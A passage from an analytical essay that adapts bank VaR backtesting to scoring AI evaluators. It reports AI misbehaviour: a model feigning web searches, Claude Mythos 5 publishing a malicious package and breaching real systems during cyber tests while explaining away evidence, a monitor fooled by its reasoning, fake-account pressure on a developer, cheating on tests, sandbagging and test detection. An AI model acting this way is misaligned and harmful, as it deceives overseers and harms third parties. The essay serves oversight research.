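These outcomes were observed, but in a simulation. The large set of prompts came from the same source as the small one, whereas real users change their prompts when they find out what works, a shift that Jones and colleagues did not study. In December 2025, OpenAI described a test closer to real use, in which new models responded to conversations that users had held with earlier ones. Through this test, its researchers discovered that GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web-browsing tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the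 web.

After release, a developer can compare a forecast rate with actual use, and it has far more data for this than a bank does. Suppose it forecasts that one conversation in 100,000 will contain some behaviour, and users have 10 million conversations a month. If the forecast is accurate, the behaviour will appear in 100 conversations a month on average, and in 117 or more in only about one month in 20. If the true rate is 30% higher, the count will reach 117 in nearly nine months out of ten. By contrast, when a VaR model's exceptions occur at three times the stated rate, the Basel rule still leaves it in the green zone in one year out of eight.

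The calculation assumes that conversations are independent and that the developer recognises every case. Neither assumption is quite true. Cases cluster because users copy successful tricks from each other, and the developer, which does its own counting, can miss some.

### Claims that a model cannot do something

A single success proves that a model can do a task. Even after many failures, someone may later succeed with another prompt, better tools, more computing time or some extra training. Evaluators call the search for such improvements elicitation, and any claim that a model can't do a task depends on how much of it they have done.

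In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how well further training brings out hidden abilities. They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Training on a handful of good demonstrations was often enough. An evaluator who had only prompted these models would have wrongly concluded that they lacked the ability.

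Even a routine software change can affect evaluation results. When METR moved its evaluations to a new software framework, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both models had scored significantly better under the old framework, probably because of how it prompted them. The gap nearly disappeared on the enlarged task set, so the effect was not large. However, METR was measuring average performance, while a safety threshold concerns the best performance anyone can get.

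An evaluator can make the claim testable by narrowing it to a failure rate of at least 95% with specified tools and computing time. Another evaluator can then check it by repeating the test. But the developer wants to know what users might achieve with methods that don't exist yet, and the narrower claim doesn't cover those. If the developer publishes the model's files, people can keep trying new methods for years.

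A refutation is at least an outcome, and it can come without anyone being harmed. But the record is one-sided. It does not distinguish claims that other evaluators have tried hard to refute from claims that nobody has re-examined. Developers also usually replace a model before people have finished finding out what it can do.

### Catastrophic misuse

The claims with the most serious consequences concern disasters, such as an epidemic that someone starts with help from an AI model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched the virologists on the test.

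Suppose an observer thinks these two figures are equally likely to be right. Ten years without such an epidemic would have a probability of 97% under the lower figure and 86% under the higher one. After those ten years, the observer should be only 53% confident in the lower figure. The experts' forecast about the virology test could be checked within months, but nobody alive is likely to see enough years to check their forecast about epidemics.

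Safeguards make it even harder to backtest a claim that a model is dangerous. A developer that believes its model is dangerous will block requests for help with weapons, and companies that sell synthetic DNA may refuse suspicious orders. If no attack follows, the model may have been harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. VaR backtests don't have this problem, because reporting a high VaR doesn't stop share prices from falling the next day.

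If an attack did occur, investigators might establish that the attacker had used a particular model. They would still have to work out whether the attacker would have succeeded without it, and one case would be little evidence of how often attackers succeed only because of such help. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

### Outcomes made by experiment

Researchers can create some of the missing outcomes by giving AI models to a randomly chosen half of a group of novices and comparing the two halves' results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes such a trial, which took place in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants tried harmless tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use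 only the internet.

In groups of about 76 people each, four with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core series of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, but chance could explain this difference too. The researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

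The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect, because few people in either group finished. If AI help had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. The models were also well out of date by late 2026.

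Testing written work gives quicker results but measures the danger less directly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a small trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. This doesn't contradict the later laboratory result, because a good plan is easier to produce than a working weapon.

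A study that compares two models directly doesn't need participants who will work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The study concerned AI research and did not test novices or misuse, but a developer could run the same kind of comparison for each new model, which would provide some of the repetition that single trials lack.

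### Cybersecurity tests that reached the internet

In 2026, an unplanned outcome disproved the assumption that a set of AI evaluations was cut off from the internet. Anthropic reported in September that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, all built by an outside partner. The model was told to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

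In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three incidents largely as operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems on the assumption that everything was simulated. By September the company had revised that view, having found that the models tended to explain away good evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the incident with clearer evidence that it was on the real internet, it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

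Anthropic acknowledges that its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The first three incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs in its initial search. Even if such runs had occurred at random, a test of 1,000 runs would have contained none of them 96% of the time. But they required a faulty environment, and Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Repeating the existing tests would therefore have helped little.

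The company has since built such a test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke them. The test therefore can't establish how often they would do the same on the real internet.

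The initial search missed the fourth incident, and Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts without finding another of similar severity. A monitor Anthropic uses to review transcripts would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too, since it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning had included an explanation that nothing was real, which the monitor treated as true. If a developer relies on such a monitor to count rare failures, the error that causes a failure also keeps it out of the count. A bank has the same problem when its VaR model and daily valuations share a mistaken assumption.

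## Whether AI evaluators could be scored by counting misses

A bank supervisor doesn't have to decide whether any single VaR figure was right, because the yearly count shows whether the bank's losses exceed its figures too often. Someone could keep a similar count of misses for the developers and government institutes that evaluate AI models. Only some capability claims can ever be checked against what happens, but an evaluator that is often wrong about those is probably less reliable about the rest. This assumes that reliability carries over from one subject to another, and an evaluator could be good at testing cyber skills and poor at testing biology.

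### Proposals that borrow from banking

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts six parts of Basel III, the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, to AI models that developers use internally. Instead of holding capital, a developer would have to do more safety work and accept limits such as network isolation and independent audits. The amount would depend partly on an estimate of how much damage a misaligned model could do:

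ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used in training. A describes how autonomously the model can act, and R describes how many users and systems it can affect. Both run from 0 to 1. With A at 0.5 and R at 0.2, the result is a tenth of C. Mehta expects developers to choose favourable values, as banks did in their own models, and so proposes standard tables for A and R. Auditors could check the values, but the proposal doesn't include comparing them with later outcomes.

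Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that such a comparison is difficult because AI risk models lack the usual test of past predictions against events. The catastrophes have not happened, near misses are poorly documented, and waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the models' purpose.

The EU's code of practice comes closer to a multiplier. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers must set a safety margin that accounts for earlier gaps or limitations in their model evaluations. Past errors should therefore widen the margin, although the code doesn't specify by how much.

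Banking also offers a way to score the people or systems that do the checking. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) proposes a test for AI agents that help banks validate their models. An agent gets credit only for faults that ordinary software wouldn't report, and loses points for falling for decoys. A missing or invalid answer counts as a miss.

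None of these proposals adds up an evaluator's misses over a year and attaches a penalty to the total. The hypothetical schemes below apply the Basel method to four things a supervisor could count.

### Capabilities reported absent

A claim that a model can't do something needs a limit and a deadline before anyone can score it. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can complete tasks of up to two hours, and claims that nobody will get it to complete four-hour tasks within the next 12 months. If anyone does, the claim is a miss. Like a VaR figure, the factor of two sets a limit that later results should exceed only rarely, for example in 5% of claims.

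An independent referee would have to judge each apparent miss. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught all five models it examined cheating on cybersecurity tasks. A model that cheats hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to test. The referee would need to see the full record of the attempt and repeat the attempt.

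Counting misses fails if nobody looks for them. A developer could improve its record by giving fewer outsiders access to its models. One remedy is to record how much effort people put into refuting each claim. Mehta suggests weighting testers' hours by their independence and access, with illustrative access weights of 1.0 for testers who can examine a model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it prompts. If the testers are equally independent, 300 hours with full access outweigh 1,000 hours of prompting (300 to 200 after weighting for access), so a claim that survives the 300 hours has passed the harder test.

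### Planted capabilities

A supervisor can get results sooner by giving evaluators specially prepared models. The people who prepare the models know what they have hidden, so they can mark the answers immediately.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a blind test of this kind at AISI with the research nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means concealing a model's true capabilities in a test. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. A second team tried to identify those two. It had 160 person-hours without training the models, then 80 more with training allowed.

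The second team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, it missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. If it had called all five models honest, it would have scored three out of five. An evaluator that flagged every model would have no misses, so a supervisor would have to include honest models in the test and count false alarms separately.

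Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the results are too few to give a detection rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. It tests for behaviours rather than capabilities, but the method is the same. An automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

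The auditor's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the rate reached 86.6% on one group of models, but on some others the tool gave almost no advantage. A supervisor could move an evaluator from one zone to another by choosing easier or harder models, so all evaluators would need to test the same mix.

A supervisor could learn a good deal from 20 planted models. Suppose an evaluator should find 90% of planted capabilities and fails the test if it misses five or more of the 20. An evaluator that finds 90% would fail about 4% of the time, while one that finds only 70% would fail 76% of the time. Taylor and colleagues' second team spent 48 person-hours per model. At that rate, testing 20 planted and 20 honest models would take 1,920 hours, about a year's work for one person, which a large developer could easily afford.

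But a good score shows only that the evaluator can find abilities that other people know how to hide. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than those a model conceals for its own reasons.

### Disagreements between developers and government institutes

A developer and a government institute can also test the same model separately and submit their results before seeing each other's. The supervisor would record a disagreement whenever the results differ by more than an agreed amount. Identifying disagreements needs little judgement if both use the same version of the model and the same test.

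Government institutes already do some of the necessary testing. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results, with margins of error, from a test of whether models can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A developer could publish its own results from such a test in the same form.

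A disagreement between a developer and an outside tester doesn't establish which is wrong, just as it didn't when banks valued the same hypothetical portfolio. Outside testers often have less access than the developer, so their lower results may reflect the restrictions on their testing.

The two sides can also agree on a result but explain it differently. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test. A count of differing results would not include this disagreement, although the two explanations have very different implications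 for safety.

### Forecasts of later test results

Evaluators could also forecast how future models will score on a named test by a certain date. If each forecast includes an upper limit that the result should exceed only 5% of the time, the supervisor can count a miss whenever the result reported by whoever runs the test is above that limit.

According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign the EU code may use forecasts produced with other developers to estimate when they will reach the next risk tier. This may improve the estimates, but if all developers rely on the same forecast, they will all miss together, and the number of misses will be of little use in judging any one of them.

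*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) includes a small trial in which researchers graded people and ten AI models on how well they predicted the results of six experiments. Scores varied widely even for the same experiment. More capable models generally predicted better, with a correlation of 0.86 across nine models, but the tenth, Astra, did not fit the pattern. Collecting more predictions about the same six experiments would do little to separate skill from luck.

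Tests also change before forecasts come due. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence. The audit found that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the same scale, testing methods changed, and many results depended on a few sources. Forecasters would therefore have to specify the benchmark version and testing method, and someone would have to keep running the old test after the field had switched to newer ones.

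### Twenty claims a year

Suppose an evaluator makes 20 claims a year, in any of these forms, and each should be right 95% of the time. If the claims are independent, the binomial formula for VaR exceptions applies here too, with 20 claims instead of 250 days and a 5% chance of a miss instead of 1%. The average is one miss a year. The probability of two or fewer is 92.5%, and of three or fewer 98.4%, so under the Basel boundaries of 95% and 99.99%, yellow begins at three misses. Red begins at six. The scheme would sort evaluators as follows:

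| Share of claims that are wrong | Average misses | Green (0–2) | Yellow (3–5) | Red (6 or more) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (as intended) | 1 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 2 | 67.7% | 31.2% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 3 | 40.5% | 52.8% | 6.7% |
| 25% | 5 | 9.1% | 52.6% | 38.3% |

An evaluator that is wrong 15% of the time, three times as often as intended, leaves the green zone in about 60% of years and reaches the red zone in about 7%. The equivalent bank model, with exceptions on 3% of days instead of 1%, leaves the green zone in 87% of years and reaches the red zone in 22%.

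The evaluator could match the bank's test with 50 claims a year rather than 250. Misses at the intended rate are five times as common as VaR exceptions, so the average would still be 2.5 a year. The zone boundaries would be five and ten misses, as for banks. An evaluator that is wrong 15% of the time would leave the green zone in 89% of years and reach red in 21%. Fifty claims a year is about one a week, which is a lot for one developer but not impossible if it tests several models in several areas.

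Independence is harder to achieve. Jackson and colleagues point out that capabilities tend to improve together, so a model that is good at one step of a cyberattack is probably good at others. One new prompting method could refute several claims about the same model. In an extreme case, the 20 claims might be four claims about each of five models, with the four always either all right or all wrong. An evaluator with the intended 5% error rate would then leave the green zone in 23% of years instead of 7.5%, and would reach the red zone about once in 44 years instead of once in 3,000.

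### What the penalty would change

The closest counterpart to a bank's extra capital is a wider safety margin, under which an AI developer must introduce safeguards while its model is further below a dangerous threshold.

Some developers already keep a safety margin. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out protocols for severe risks from its most capable models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Google uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds to keep a "safety buffer" before a model reaches a critical capability level. Google also adjusts the tests' frequency or sensitivity when progress speeds up. The institute's description doesn't give the buffer's size or connect it to past misses.

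With a numerical threshold, we can work out how misses could widen the margin. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, sets a cyber threshold at tasks that would take a median human expert eight hours. A model reaches it when it can solve such tasks half the time. With a margin of a factor of two, the developer would introduce safeguards once its model can do four-hour tasks.

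Suppose the evaluator's claims all have the form "nobody will get more than twice the measured task length out of this model within a year". Suppose also that its errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, centred on the measured figure. The margin should then cover 1.645 standard deviations, which leaves 5% of results above it. Three misses in 20 imply an error rate of 15%, so the factor of two actually covers only 1.036 standard deviations. To restore the intended 5%, the margin must rise to

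2^(1.645 / 1.036) = 3.0

The Basel Committee used the same reasoning to set its multipliers. The last column below assumes that the task length models can handle doubles every four months, roughly the rate that METR's general task measurements imply for March 2025 to November 2026:

| Misses in 20 claims | Implied error rate | Margin | Safeguards begin at | Progress covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
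| 0–2 | Up to 10% | 2.0 | 4 hours | 4 months |
| 3 | 15% | 3.0 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 6 months |
| 4 | 20% | 3.9 | 2 hours 4 minutes | 8 months |
| 5 | 25% | 5.4 | 1 hour 29 minutes | 10 months |
| 6 | 30% | 8.8 | 55 minutes | 13 months |

A bank's multiplier never rises by more than a third, whereas this margin more than quadruples. The margin grows more because six misses in 20 claims imply an error rate of 30%, while ten exceptions in 250 days imply only 4%. Like the Basel calculation, this one wrongly treats the observed rate as the true rate. If a good evaluator had three misses through bad luck, its developer would have to introduce safeguards about two months early. That seems tolerable when the risk is severe, but developers would certainly object.

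The supervisor could instead require more frequent testing. In METR's example, the developer runs lighter tests every time effective computing power doubles, and a full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The supervisor could require an evaluator in the yellow zone to test at every 1.4-fold increase, which would double the number of tests. This would help if capabilities had grown unnoticed between tests, but not if the evaluator kept making the same mistake.

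The harshest penalty would be to lose the right to self-assess, much as a trading desk can lose permission to use its model. The bank must then use the supervisor's formula, but no such formula exists for AI capabilities. The developer might instead have to accept an outside evaluator's findings, or treat each new model as dangerous until an outsider had tested it. Either would be a large change from current practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 25% for outside validation of its risk models because only the developer approves them.

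### Objections to keeping score

A miss may be discovered too late to matter. If someone discovers a dangerous capability 11 months after release, criminals may have found it too. A yearly count is also slow for a field in which task lengths can grow eightfold in a year. The count can only change how much the supervisor trusts the evaluator's next claim, so it can't protect anyone from the model that caused the miss, and the supervisor can get the same information before a release from planted capabilities. The objection is strongest for capabilities where a single miss could be catastrophic, and for those a wide margin from the start matters more than any count.

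Developers also replace their models so often that last year's misses may concern models nobody uses any more. Those misses can still be informative if the evaluator's methods haven't changed, because the count scores the methods. Similarly, a bank's backtest is informative even though its positions change every day, because its risk model stays the same. If the evaluator has changed its methods too, it can argue, perhaps correctly, that the old misses no longer count against it, as a bank can after repairing its model.

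A model that performs below its ability in tests is a more serious problem. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A hidden ability counts as a miss only if users later bring it out, so the evaluator keeps a perfect record if the model hides it from everyone who looks.

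Developers have begun to check for sandbagging. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that Anthropic looked for it in Claude Mythos Preview during a 24-hour review before using the model internally. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Removing it is mainly what an evaluator needs to find out what a model can do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating any result as a lower bound and keeping a conservative margin, which would also help with ordinary testing errors.

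A penalty for misses would also tempt developers to make vaguer claims, such as "the model provides limited assistance", which nobody can refute. The supervisor could require a standard form that states the task, the limit, the permitted tools and the deadline, and count any claim without them as a miss. Basel rules also count a day without a VaR figure as a miss. Some important judgements won't fit the form, and the supervisor would have to leave them out of the count.

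It is harder to stop an evaluator from making easy claims. Suppose 15 of its 20 claims are certain to be right and the other five each have a 15% chance of being wrong. The evaluator would reach the yellow zone in less than 3% of years, compared with 60% if all 20 claims had a 15% chance of being wrong. The supervisor should therefore choose the subjects, or require claims of the "no more than twice the measured result" kind, which adjust to each model. It could also compare the evaluator's record with that of a simple forecast, such as one that extends a past trend.

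An evaluator could avoid misses altogether by reporting every capability as present. A bank could do the same by reporting a very high VaR, but it would then have to hold more capital. Overreporting capabilities would have a similar drawback if the evaluator's findings were binding, because the developer would have to introduce safeguards it might not need.

### An automatic rule or expert judgement

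A scoring system doesn't settle who declares that a model has reached a threshold. Under an automatic rule, safeguards would apply as soon as the measured result, multiplied by the margin, reached the threshold. With METR's eight-hour threshold and a margin of two, a result of four hours would trigger the safeguards. The developer couldn't reopen the question just before a profitable release, when it would be most tempted to explain the result away.

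But such a rule would also act on faulty measurements. A model might pass the test by cheating. A change of tasks like the one that raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% would move another model from 5 hours 10 minutes to the eight-hour threshold. Experts could recognise both problems. They are also needed to judge thresholds without a number, such as whether a model gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon.

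Expert judgement is less reliable when the experts are not independent, and those employed by the developer face the same pressure as a bank's own risk managers. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that supervision may be the best way to manage the risks without stifling innovation. A supervisor would need enough technical staff to challenge the developer's experts. Otherwise, it would depend on their explanations.

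Mehta proposes a middle course called "guided discretion", borrowed from the way authorities set extra capital for banks during credit booms. The authority would have to respond publicly to changes in a published indicator of AI progress but could decide what to do. Separately, a model that crossed a declared danger threshold in a test could trigger tighter controls at once.

When a test result crosses a threshold, it seems best for safeguards to apply automatically and for experts to be able to lift them. The developer could then try to show an outside body that the model cheated or the test was faulty, but would bear the burden of proof, as a bank does in the yellow zone. The outside body could also consider the evaluators' record. A developer whose evaluators had one miss in 50 claims would deserve a more sympathetic hearing than one whose evaluators had ten.
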